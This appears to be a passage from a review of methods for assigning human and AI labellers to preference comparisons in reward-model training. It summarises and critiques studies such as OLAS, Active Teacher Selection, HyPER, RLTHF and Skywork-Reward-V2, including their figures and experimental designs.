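Alternatively, the buyer can learn workers' skills from their answers. *Treating Crowdsourcing as Examination* (2022) distinguishes offline assignment, where the buyer knows everyone's skills in advance, from online assignment, which starts at random and improves as answers come in. One online system, QASCA, keeps a table for each worker showing how often they give one answer when another is correct. After each round, it updates these tables and its estimates of the correct answers, then sends the next task to the worker most likely to get it right.

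*Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2013) reports theoretical results in which adaptive assignment beats a fixed plan when both the workers and the tasks are diverse. A buyer whose labellers all have similar skills would gain little from adaptive assignment.

Always choosing the labeller with the best score so far can exclude good labellers, because early scores depend heavily on luck. A programmer who is right 85% of the time has a 6% chance of getting at least two of their first three gold questions wrong. If the system then sends that person no more code, their low score will never be corrected. Online methods therefore set aside some tasks for exploration, giving them to people who don't currently look like the best choice. *Task Recommendation in Crowdsourcing Based on Learning Preferences and Reliabilities* (2018) describes an algorithm that occasionally gives each worker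 the same tasks again to estimate their reliability.

Researchers often test these methods on much simpler tasks than judging two chatbot answers. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that researchers tested the Dual Task Assigner, an algorithm for workers of unknown skill, by having people classify ellipses and translate text.

### Sending the hardest items to the best labellers

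*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) assigns work by difficulty instead of subject. Active learning uses a model's predictions during training to help choose which items people label next, usually the ones with the least certain predictions. People also tend to find those items hard, so they may label them wrong more often.

OLAS gives each labeller one overall accuracy score and a limit on the number of items per round. It does not include prices or separate scores for different subjects. It assumes that the chance of a wrong label rises with the model's uncertainty and falls with the labeller's accuracy. Each item gets one label. To make the worst label in the batch as reliable as possible, OLAS ranks the items by uncertainty and the labellers by accuracy, then gives the most uncertain items to the most accurate labeller until that person reaches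 the limit. OLAS also does not buy labels whose estimated chance of error is above a set threshold, so weak labellers may get no work.

Making the least accurate label as accurate as possible can reduce the total number of correct labels. Suppose an expert is right 55% of the time on a very hard comparison and 95% on a moderately hard one, while a novice is right 50% and 70% of the time. OLAS would give the expert the very hard comparison, for an average of 1.25 correct labels out of two. Giving the expert the moderately hard one instead would average 1.45. This matters a lot for preference labels because a reward model is often unsure about close calls, where expertise hardly helps.

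The most realistic test used 700 music clips that 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open crowd platform, had sorted into ten genres. Their accuracy averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The next table shows the F1 scores of a classifier trained on the labels and tested on recognising genres in new clips. F1 penalises both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1.

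| How the method chose clips | Random labellers | Best labellers on the most uncertain clips |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.650 | 0.677 |
| Most uncertain first | 0.671 | 0.690 |

Assignment added about two to three points. Full OLAS, which also rejects unreliable labels, scored 0.682, slightly below the simpler rule's 0.690. Majority voting scored lowest, at 0.577, probably in part because it uses several labels on each clip and so covers fewer clips. However, most of the labels in the test were generated by a formula fitted to the real data, because each worker had labelled only a small part of the collection and the formula filled in any missing label that a method needed.

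In tests with simulated errors, OLAS usually came first, sometimes by a wide margin. On a set of heart-disease records it scored 0.778, while no other method exceeded 0.404. The simulation's design helps explain the gap, because a label was wrong whenever its estimated noise reached 0.2, and OLAS rejected any label with noise above 0.2, so almost every label it bought was correct. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules are not fully independent. On the same records, matching labellers to items without the rejection rule did slightly worse than random assignment.

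A further test used simulated technicians and real warranty claims from Ford, where several of the researchers work. OLAS scored 0.103, against 0.094 for random selection and assignment. Its lead over majority voting was too small to rule out chance. All these tests used classifiers built from decision trees, so they don't show whether the method would improve a language-model reward model.

The method also makes its own skill estimates harder to correct, because a labeller with a low early score gets only easy items and cannot show skill on difficult ones. Ahadi and colleagues suggest reserving a small part of the budget for items outside each person's usual range, which would also serve as exploration.

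### Assignment without an answer key

OLAS needs gold questions to estimate each labeller's accuracy. Keswani, Celis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Closed-Loop Models for Task Allocation*, try to learn who should label what without any. Their system works as follows:

1. Start with a rough guess, called a prior, of how well each labeller suits each category.
2. For each item, draw a small committee, favouring labellers with high weights for that kind of item.
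3. Treat the committee's majority vote as the right answer.
4. Raise the weights of members who agreed with it and lower the others'.

Without a useful prior, this loop can preserve the labellers' weaknesses. Suppose 70% of labellers are always right about code but guess about medicine, and the other 30% are always right about medicine but guess about code. If the system starts by choosing labellers at random, 85% of code labels and 65% of medical labels are right. Keswani and colleagues prove that the feedback doesn't narrow this gap on average. Their proof uses committees of one, where the labeller's answer always matches the committee's. Larger committees could help because random guesses cancel out, but they would make things worse if most labellers believed the same medical myth.

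The team tested two ways to use the prior. Strict-Matching uses it only to set the starting weights. Smooth-Matching keeps mixing it with what the system has learned, and after t items gives it a weight of

μ = T / (t + T)

where a larger T makes the prior fade more slowly.

In a simulation with three labellers, each was always right in one category and right 20% of the time in the other two. The prior gave a weight of 0.7 to the expert in each category and 0.15 to each of the other two labellers. Smooth-Matching produced 90% correct labels and Strict-Matching 79%, compared with 41% to 50% for three methods without a prior.

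Much of this success came from the prior. It ranked the right expert first for every item, so a buyer who knew the categories and always followed it would have got every label right. With T set at 10,000 and a dataset of 10,000 items, the prior also kept at least half the weight throughout a single pass through the data. The simulation shows that a good prior helps when most labellers are wrong outside their own field, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the system learns.

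The second test used real labels from about 1,000 people, who had judged whether online comments attacked someone's identity. About a third identified as African American, about a third identified as LGBTQ, and the rest were a control group. The prior favoured labellers who belonged to the group a comment was about. The results are AUC scores, which measure the chance that a randomly chosen attack is rated above a randomly chosen harmless comment. Guessing would score 0.50.

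| Method | Standard: majority of a separate group of labellers | Standard: majority of labellers from the group concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth-Matching | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Strict-Matching | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Methods without a prior | 0.60 | 0.64–0.66 |

Matching labellers to comments hardly helped by the first standard. It helped more by the second, but the labellers who set that standard could also be assigned comments, which probably raised the scores. The developer still has to decide whose judgement counts before it can say which assignment is better. This experiment didn't train a reward model either.

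A buyer of preference labels could use labellers' qualifications as the prior, for example by sending medical comparisons to nurses at first. But there is little evidence that qualifications predict accuracy, and Keswani and colleagues warn that a wrong prior can derail the whole process. They also suggest adding each labeller's price to the quantity the system minimises, but didn't test this.

### Extra votes only where early ones disagree

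A buyer who wants several votes on a comparison can order them in stages and stop once the majority is settled. If the first two of three generalists agree, the third can't change the result. With 80% accuracy and independent errors, the first two disagree on 32% of comparisons, so the buyer needs 2.32 votes on average. This cuts the average cost from $15 to $11.60 and keeps accuracy at 90%. For seven votes at 70% accuracy, stopping as soon as four people agree cuts the average cost from $35 to about $27. That is less than the $30 for a specialist, who is still right slightly more often.

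Disagreement can also show where to use a specialist. Suppose two 80% generalists judge each comparison, and the 85% specialist decides when they disagree. The result is right 91% of the time for an average of $19.60, while the specialist alone costs $30 and is right 85% of the time. With the misconception described earlier, accuracy is 87% and the average cost is about $16, because the generalists agree on a wrong answer more often and the specialist never sees those comparisons. The specialist may also be less than 85% accurate on the comparisons that generalists disagree about, since these may be harder than average.

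Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, tested a more selective way to reduce the number of votes. They had about a million answers from 94 people to questions about street images, such as whether an object was a human being. Each question had five to twelve answers. Their system predicted which planned answers would differ from the eventual majority and cancelled them. It cancelled an answer only if the question already had at least three answers and fewer than 20% of those dissented.

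In a simulation on these records, the system cancelled 35% of the answers, which would have saved about 92 hours of work. More than 99.9% of the majority labels stayed the same. Cancelling the same number of answers at random changed more labels. Of the 87 workers, 19 lost no tasks and 68 lost some. Nine of those 68 lost more than half of their tasks.

Preference labels would probably allow smaller savings than the image labels, because labellers would agree less often. Only 4.2% of the image answers differed from the majority, so three people would usually agree. InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate fits labellers who are each right 84% of the time, and three such labellers would be unanimous on only 60% of comparisons.

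A more serious problem is that Liao and colleagues measured quality against the majority vote rather than the truth, so a shared mistake counts as a correct label. And because their system cancels the answers most likely to differ from the majority, it would tend to exclude people with unusual tastes. A reward model trained on the remaining labels would learn too large a difference in score between responses that divide opinion.

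### Asking specialists only about their own field

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such answers to measure how often an AI system is right on multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. Each option belongs to a different field, and the buyer picks one at random and asks a specialist in its field whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, that option is ruled out, and a yes settles the question.

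Suppose there are K options, and the AI avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of the questions. Its accuracy is then

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.90, the accuracy is 70%. A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the buyer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to get the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and 80% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

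In a test on medical abstracts, an AI model's accuracy was estimated at 70.4% from full answers and 68.8% from "no" answers alone. Combining the two gave an estimate of 69.7%, with less random variation than either. Yin and colleagues also used "no" answers to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But the researchers generated all the specialists' answers from known correct ones, while real specialists may be unsure and their fields overlap.

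The method has no advantage in an ordinary comparison of two responses, because ruling one out is the same as choosing the other, so the specialist has to know the full answer. Splitting the question can still help with prompts that span several fields. For the paracetamol formula, the nurse would check only the dose in each response and the programmer only the formula. If one response passes both checks and the other fails one, the first is preferred, and no one has to judge a whole response. If one response has the wrong dose and the other a broken formula, the developer's instructions need to specify which failure is worse.

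## Does assignment by skill and category reduce reward model error?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether assignment by skill and category reduces reward model error. To run one, a developer would send the same comparisons to matched specialists and generalists, spend the same amount on each group, train a language-model reward model on each set of labels, and check both models against trusted answers. AI laboratories and labelling companies may have done this privately.

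Equal spending complicates the experiment's design. At the illustrative prices of $30 and $5 a label, one specialist label costs as much as six generalist labels. The developer could have six generalists vote on the same comparison the specialist labels, or give them six different comparisons. This choice could change whether specialists or generalists perform better in the experiment.

The published experiments address related questions, not this one directly. Simulations show what a developer could gain by choosing among labellers of known skill. Experiments with real labels mostly test which comparisons should go to people and which to an AI labeller.

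### Choosing the best simulated labeller

The closest test of assignment by category used no human labellers and no language model. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) trained two simulated machines: a two-legged walker and a cart that has to balance a pole. For each comparison, one of four simulated labellers chose the better of two short clips of a machine's movement.

Each labeller had a speciality. In the earlier formula, the reliability parameter β was one number per person. Here it depends on the clips, A and B:

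β(A, B) = exp(−‖b([g(A), g(B)] − c)‖²)

The function g reduces each clip to one or a few numbers. The labeller's speciality is centred at c, and b controls how quickly skill falls with distance from c. β is 1 at c and close to 0 far from it, where the labeller picks almost at random.

Suppose clip A is better by a reward gap of 2.2. A labeller with β = 1 chooses it 90% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 only 55% of the time. If one of the four labellers is a specialist with β = 1 for this pair and the other three have β = 0.1, a labeller drawn at random chooses clip A 64% of the time. On the information measure used earlier for random flips, the specialist's label counts as 0.64 and the random labeller's as 0.08, so choosing the specialist is worth as much as buying eight times as many labels from labellers drawn at random.

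The researchers built their test on PEBBLE, an existing learning algorithm that works in a loop:

1. The machine moves around, and the software stores clips of what it did.
2. The software selects pairs of clips, favouring those on which several reward models disagree.
3. It sends each pair to a labeller and records the choice.
4. It retrains the reward models on the choices so far.
5. The machine practises with the learned reward, which produces new clips.

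The baseline picked a random labeller in step 3. The alternative, max-β, picked the labeller with the highest β for that pair. Under both rules, each pair went to one labeller and the labels cost nothing. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the final score over five runs. A perfect score is 1,000.

| Labeller | Pairs of clips | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
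| Best | Reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Best | Clips are similar | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Best | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the best labeller more than tripled the walking score, a gain of 631 points with a margin of error of roughly 220. The balancing gain of 360 points is much less certain. Its margin is about 490 points because there were only five runs and their scores varied widely.

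The last two rows show the effect of a remedy for comparisons that span two specialities. If clip A belongs to one labeller's field and clip B to another's, β is low for every labeller. Pairing similar clips avoids this, but it can also produce pairs from which the reward model learns little. The differences between the three methods of choosing pairs are all small enough to be due to chance.

A real buyer should expect a smaller gain from assignment. The software read each labeller's β directly, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say won't be feasible with real people. The baseline also treated all labels as equally reliable, so weighting labels by reliability might have recovered part of the gain without assignment. The scores measure how well the machine moved rather than reward model error, though they would usually rise as that error fell.

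### Why the most reliable labeller isn't always the best choice

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a less reliable labeller can be more useful than the most reliable one when a reward model has to learn how much better one item is than another. Max-β is based on the assumption that the most reliable labeller is always the most useful.

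A labeller who never makes a mistake chooses the better response every time, whether the reward gap is 1 or 5. A labeller with β = 1 errs more often when the gap is small, so the mistakes reveal its size. For a gap of 2.2, one label from this person carries about twice as much information about the size as a label from someone with β = 2. It carries about 37 times as much as a label from someone with β = 4, who almost never errs at that distance. (The measure here is Fisher information, a standard way to compare how precisely different data pin down a number.)

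The team's algorithm takes advantage of this:

1. Draw two items at random.
2. For each labeller, work out how likely each answer is and how much error would remain in the reward estimates after hearing it.
3. Ask the labeller with the lowest expected remaining error.
4. Update the estimates, and repeat until little uncertainty is left.

The test used 21 simulated labellers, with β values spread evenly from 0 to 4. They compared restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. Over 100 questions, the algorithm estimated the value of these features more accurately than three simpler rules: always asking the most reliable labeller, asking one at random, and always asking one with β = 1. It began with the most reliable labellers to determine which features made a restaurant better, then moved to less reliable ones to determine by how much.

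This result doesn't justify hiring weaker labellers. The method works because the simulated mistakes follow the formula exactly and the algorithm knows every β. A person who clicks the wrong button one time in ten does so whatever the size of the gap, so those mistakes give no information about it. Reward model error also depends only on which response the model ranks first, so a developer who wants to lower it usually gains most from a reliable labeller. Each simulated labeller's β was the same on every question, and none charged a fee, so the test did not cover categories or prices.

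### When a label is worth its price

A buyer also has to decide whether another label is worth buying. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) describe this choice as a "hidden utility bandit" in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, called arms, and must find out which pays best. In the hidden version, the gambler sees a machine's result but not its value, and can pay a labeller to compare two of the possible results.

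The main example is a system that recommends research papers to a PhD student. The papers are about applications, benchmarks or theory, and three conferences publish them in different proportions. Each day the system either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant.

The system can't always find the best conference from the order of the three kinds alone. Suppose 80% of one conference's papers are about applications and 20% about theory, while 80% of another's are about benchmarks and 20% about applications. If an applications paper is worth 8, a benchmarks paper 5 and a theory paper 1, the average paper is worth 6.6 at the first conference and 5.6 at the second. If an applications paper is worth only 6, the averages are 5.0 and 5.2, so the second conference is better. A professor who is always right would give the same answers in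 both cases, because the order of the kinds is the same.

The Active Teacher Selection algorithm decides what to do each day as follows:

1. It keeps a probability for every possible combination of paper values and conference proportions.
2. For each available action, it simulates many possible futures. To estimate the value of the days beyond the end of a simulation, it assumes the system keeps choosing the conference that looks best.
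3. It takes the action with the highest expected total, after subtracting any professor's fee and giving later rewards less weight.
4. It updates the probabilities with the result.

The algorithm therefore buys a label only when the answer might improve later recommendations enough to outweigh both the label's cost and the recommendation that the student misses that day.

Freedman and colleagues ran the system for 1,000 steps on 20 versions of the problem, 25 times each. In one variant the algorithm chose which professor to ask, and in the other it decided when to ask but got a random professor. The variant that chose the professor earned more throughout and estimated the papers' values much more accurately. With random professors, the algorithm typically failed to find the best conference.

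The professors differed extremely in skill, which favours assignment. Their β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. The first always guesses. When comparing papers worth 8 and 1, the second is right only 51.7% of the time, and the third is practically always right. Assigning that comparison to the best professor instead of a random one therefore raises accuracy from about 67% to almost 100%.

Another, even weaker baseline was meant to represent ordinary RLHF, where developers collect a fixed batch of labels before they use the reward model. It explored for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then kept recommending whichever conference looked best. But it took all its labels from the second professor, whose labels are close to random, so its results can't show how much of the algorithm's lead came from better timing.

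The professors charged no fees in these runs. In a further test, they charged 1, 2 and 3 units, and the researchers then multiplied all the fees by a common factor. As fees rose, the algorithm asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less. The test doesn't show whether a fixed budget is better spent on one expensive labeller or several cheap ones.

A second example, a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, replaces the professors with medical tests of different price and accuracy. In the simulation, a symptom survey costs $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test $62. The algorithm found the best vaccine with few tests. A rule that never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial but never learned which vaccine was best. The prices in the model are a tenth of what the paper's stated conversion from dollars gives, so this example is a poor guide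 to how the algorithm handles expensive labels.

Active Teacher Selection has to know each labeller's β, and Freedman and colleagues propose a way to estimate it. If a labeller chooses the worse of two items in a share P of attempts, then

β × gap = ln(1/P − 1)

On the same comparison, a labeller who errs 10% of the time has log-odds of 2.2 of answering correctly, and one who errs 35% of the time has log-odds of 0.62, so the first labeller's β is about 3.5 times as high. In simulations with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to tell a guesser from a good labeller, but probably not to choose between two competent ones. A real labeller would also remember a repeated comparison, so a buyer would have to use a set of similarly difficult gold questions instead.

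The method doesn't yet scale to language models. It keeps a probability for every possible set of values, which is practical for three kinds of paper but not for a reward model that can score any text. Freedman and colleagues suggest that developers could use approximations, but call this a significant engineering challenge.

### How far simulated labellers can be trusted

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024) checked whether simulated labels lead to the same results as human ones. They used the same kind of simulated walker as Daniels-Koch and Freedman and trained it to stand, walk and run. The human label for each pair of clips was the majority choice of 50 people. The simulated labeller always chose the clip that scored higher on a hand-written formula for the task.

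Each walker learned from 1,000 labelled pairs, delivered in ten rounds. The table shows each walker's performance as a share of that of a walker trained directly on the formula.

| Task | Before the last round: human labels | Before the last round: simulated labels | After the last round: human labels | After the last round: simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
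| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human and simulated labels gave almost the same results until the last round, after which the simulated labels were clearly better. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that as the walker improved, the clips became too similar for people to guide it further. Language-model developers often face the same difficulty, because they ask people to compare two good answers from the same model.

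The test also favoured the simulated labeller, because the same formula produced its labels and scored the walker. People may have had a different idea of a good walk. The walker that learned to "walk" from human labels ran, with both feet off the ground at once. After the first round, when both kinds of labeller had judged the same clips, human labels gave better results on all three tasks. The largest difference was in walking, where human labels scored 0.87 and simulated labels 0.69.

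A gain from assignment in simulation is therefore reasonable evidence that a method can work, but poor evidence of how large the gain would be with people. Even this may overstate the evidence, because the simulated labeller in this test never made a mistake, whereas the assignment experiments depend on labellers who make mistakes in a particular pattern. Also, nobody in the Apple experiment had a speciality, so its results don't show whether people's skill declines with distance from their own field as smoothly as the formula for β assumes.

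### Sending each comparison to a person or an AI

Evidence from language models begins with a simpler choice between two sources of labels. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a router called HyPER that assigns each comparison to people or to a language model. They developed it on MultiPref, where every comparison has labels from both. The router works in two stages:

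1. The team trains a prediction model to estimate how well a reward model would score on a chosen test if it learned from a given combination of human and AI labels.
2. The router then searches for the combination with the highest predicted score.

The router searches for the set of human labels that would improve the reward model most, so it doesn't need to determine which label is correct for any single comparison.

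Reward models trained on the chosen mix did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than those trained on human or AI labels alone. The mix also did better with other preference datasets and base models. On other benchmarks, where the reward model had to pick the best of several responses, the gain was 2% to 3%.

The smaller gain is probably a better guide to practical value. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer tests sometimes rose, but sometimes fell or stayed the same. They also cite earlier studies in which RewardBench scores were weakly or even inversely related to how useful a reward model was in practice. If HyPER's prediction model learned from RewardBench scores, the router may also have favoured whatever raises scores on that test.

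Prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity benefited most from human labels. A plausible explanation is that AI labellers already handle simple prompts well, while the hardest prompts are too difficult for many people too. This is the closest example in real preference data of a skill table improving a reward model, but the table has only two rows, "people" and "AI", so a buyer can't tell from it whether the people should have been specialists. Some of the gain over a single source may also come from mixing the labels, because people and AI labellers have different biases and mixing keeps either set from dominating the training data.

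### People as correctors of AI labels

A developer can also let an AI label everything and pay people to check the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Their method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, following written principles and a few examples.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels.
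3. They rank the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
4. Where the reward model disagrees most strongly, they reverse the label without asking anyone. People label the comparisons next in the ranking.
5. The next training set combines the human labels, each repeated several times, with the AI labels that the reward model supports. It leaves out most of the doubtful ones.
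6. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

Like the error-detection methods described earlier, this method catches scattered mistakes but not consistent ones. If GPT-4o keeps making the same mistake, the reward model learns it and ranks the mistaken labels as trustworthy.

On HH-RLHF, the method raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels equal in number to 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels equal to 7%. Compared with having humans label randomly chosen comparisons, the gain per human label was 15.9 times as high on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as high on TL;DR. Random checking does badly because most AI labels are already right. If GPT-4o is wrong a quarter of the time, replacing a random 6% of its labels corrects only 1.5% of the dataset.

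The team ran the rounds on a random quarter of the data, and people labelled about 24% of the comparisons in that quarter, roughly as many as GPT-4o would have got wrong. The checking was therefore less selective than the overall figure of 6% suggests. Much of the saving came from leaving the other three-quarters to the final reward model. A developer considering this method should also find out how well a reward model does when trained on the same number of human labels and no AI labels.

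Xu and colleagues then trained a language model with DPO on each set of labels. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge how often each trained model's answers beat those from before the training.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a selected 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
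| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selective labelling beat full human labelling by about two points on both datasets. The experiment varied which comparisons people labelled, and the human labels in both conditions came from the same datasets. It did not compare specialists with crowdworkers, so it doesn't show that a few expert judgements are worth more than many from a crowd.

Choosing the right comparisons wasn't enough by itself. In a separate test over five rounds, the full method, which repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful AI labels, reached 87.7% accuracy on HH-RLHF. Without those two steps, accuracy was 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels. A developer who pays for targeted corrections and then mixes them into a much larger set of uncorrected labels may gain almost no accuracy from them.

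### The same people with better tools

The Skywork project's comparison is more directly relevant to whom to hire, because it kept the labellers the same and changed the resources they had. They labelled three sets of preference pairs, each under different conditions. Liu and colleagues then trained a reward model on each resulting set of labels and averaged each model's scores over several benchmarks.

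| What labellers worked with | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI assistants and strict checking rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model wrote the notes, which gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good answer, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Under the strictest rules, labellers had to check facts with a search engine, and for coding questions they had a language model run the code. They could consult AI assistants, which NVIDIA had forbidden for HelpSteer3-Preference, but had to make the final judgement themselves.

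Before relabelling, reward models trained on the three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points from unaided labelling could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 points when the same people could check their answers is much too large to be chance.

If a generalist with a search engine and a way to run code can judge a programming comparison correctly, the buyer may not need to pay for a software engineer. The savings depend on how long labelling takes, and the benchmark scores don't measure the extra time labellers spend looking things up. Specialists with the same tools might do even better, but the experiment didn't test this.

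Tools should help most where an answer can be checked, and the Skywork rules treated objective and subjective pairs differently. But the average scores in the table combine the two, so we can't tell whether the 3.2 points came mainly from objective pairs. Liu and colleagues cite concurrent work in which more training data improved reward models on objective preferences but not on subjective ones.

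### Cleaner data, easier pairs and stronger AI labellers

In several of these experiments, more changed than who supplied the label.

| Study | Labellers | Compared with | Cost control | What else could explain the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels-Koch and Freedman | Simulated, with specialities | Random labeller | One free label per pair | The baseline ignored who gave each label |
| Barnett and colleagues | Simulated, no specialities | Most reliable, random or β = 1 labeller | 100 free questions each | Errors followed the assumed formula exactly |
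| Freedman and colleagues | Simulated, no specialities | Random labeller | Free in the main test, with fees in another | Two of the three labellers were close to guessing |
| Miranda and colleagues | Real people and an AI | Either source alone | Cheaper than using people only | Mixing two sources, or fitting the test |
| Xu and colleagues | Recorded human labels and an AI | Random or full human labelling | Same number of human labels as the random baseline | Removal and relabelling of doubtful pairs |
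| Liu and colleagues | The same real people throughout | The same people without tools | Extra time not counted | Help from AI assistants |

Cleaner data is the most likely alternative to assignment as an explanation for selective labelling's two-point lead over full human labelling, and Xu and colleagues offer it themselves. Their final reward model relabelled every comparison, which smoothed out scattered human errors, but they didn't relabel the fully human dataset before training on it. A fairer test would train a reward model on all the human labels, use it to relabel the comparisons in the same way, and then compare the results. If the lead disappeared, selection would still save money, but it would no longer look better than having people label every comparison.

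The Skywork results also suggest that removing bad pairs can matter more than adding new ones. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the starting model. After checking and filtering, about 290,000 pairs were enough to beat the previous best open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. But filtering doesn't always help, and the simulated walker did not improve meaningfully when Metcalf and colleagues kept only the pairs on which people largely agreed.

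Easier comparisons may have inflated the accuracy figures for HH-RLHF. In the random sample of 100 helpfulness labels that Min and colleagues had people check, a perfect reward model would match the 69 correct labels and about half of the 18 ties, for a score of roughly 78%. The selective method reached 89.6%, and 91.8% after the final relabelling. The test comparisons were probably clearer, or their labels cleaner, than those in the original dataset, though sampling error and the harmlessness comparisons might account for some of the difference. The gains might be smaller on ordinary, messier data.

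The strength of the AI labeller seems to have mattered little once people had corrected some of the labels. Xu and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model whose labels started out 2.6 points less accurate on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points less accurate on TL;DR. After people had labelled 10% of the data, the gap had shrunk to 0.4 points on HH-RLHF, and GPT-4o mini was 0.2 points ahead on TL;DR.

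Some of the human labels in the Skywork experiment may have come from AI assistants. Copied AI answers probably don't explain the whole gain, because in a separate test a group of language models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3. Newer models have since overtaken the AI labellers used in both experiments. A stronger AI labeller would leave fewer errors for people to correct, and the remaining errors might be in subjects where an ordinary contractor couldn't spot them either. Specialists might then be worth more per comparison, even if developers needed far fewer of their labels.
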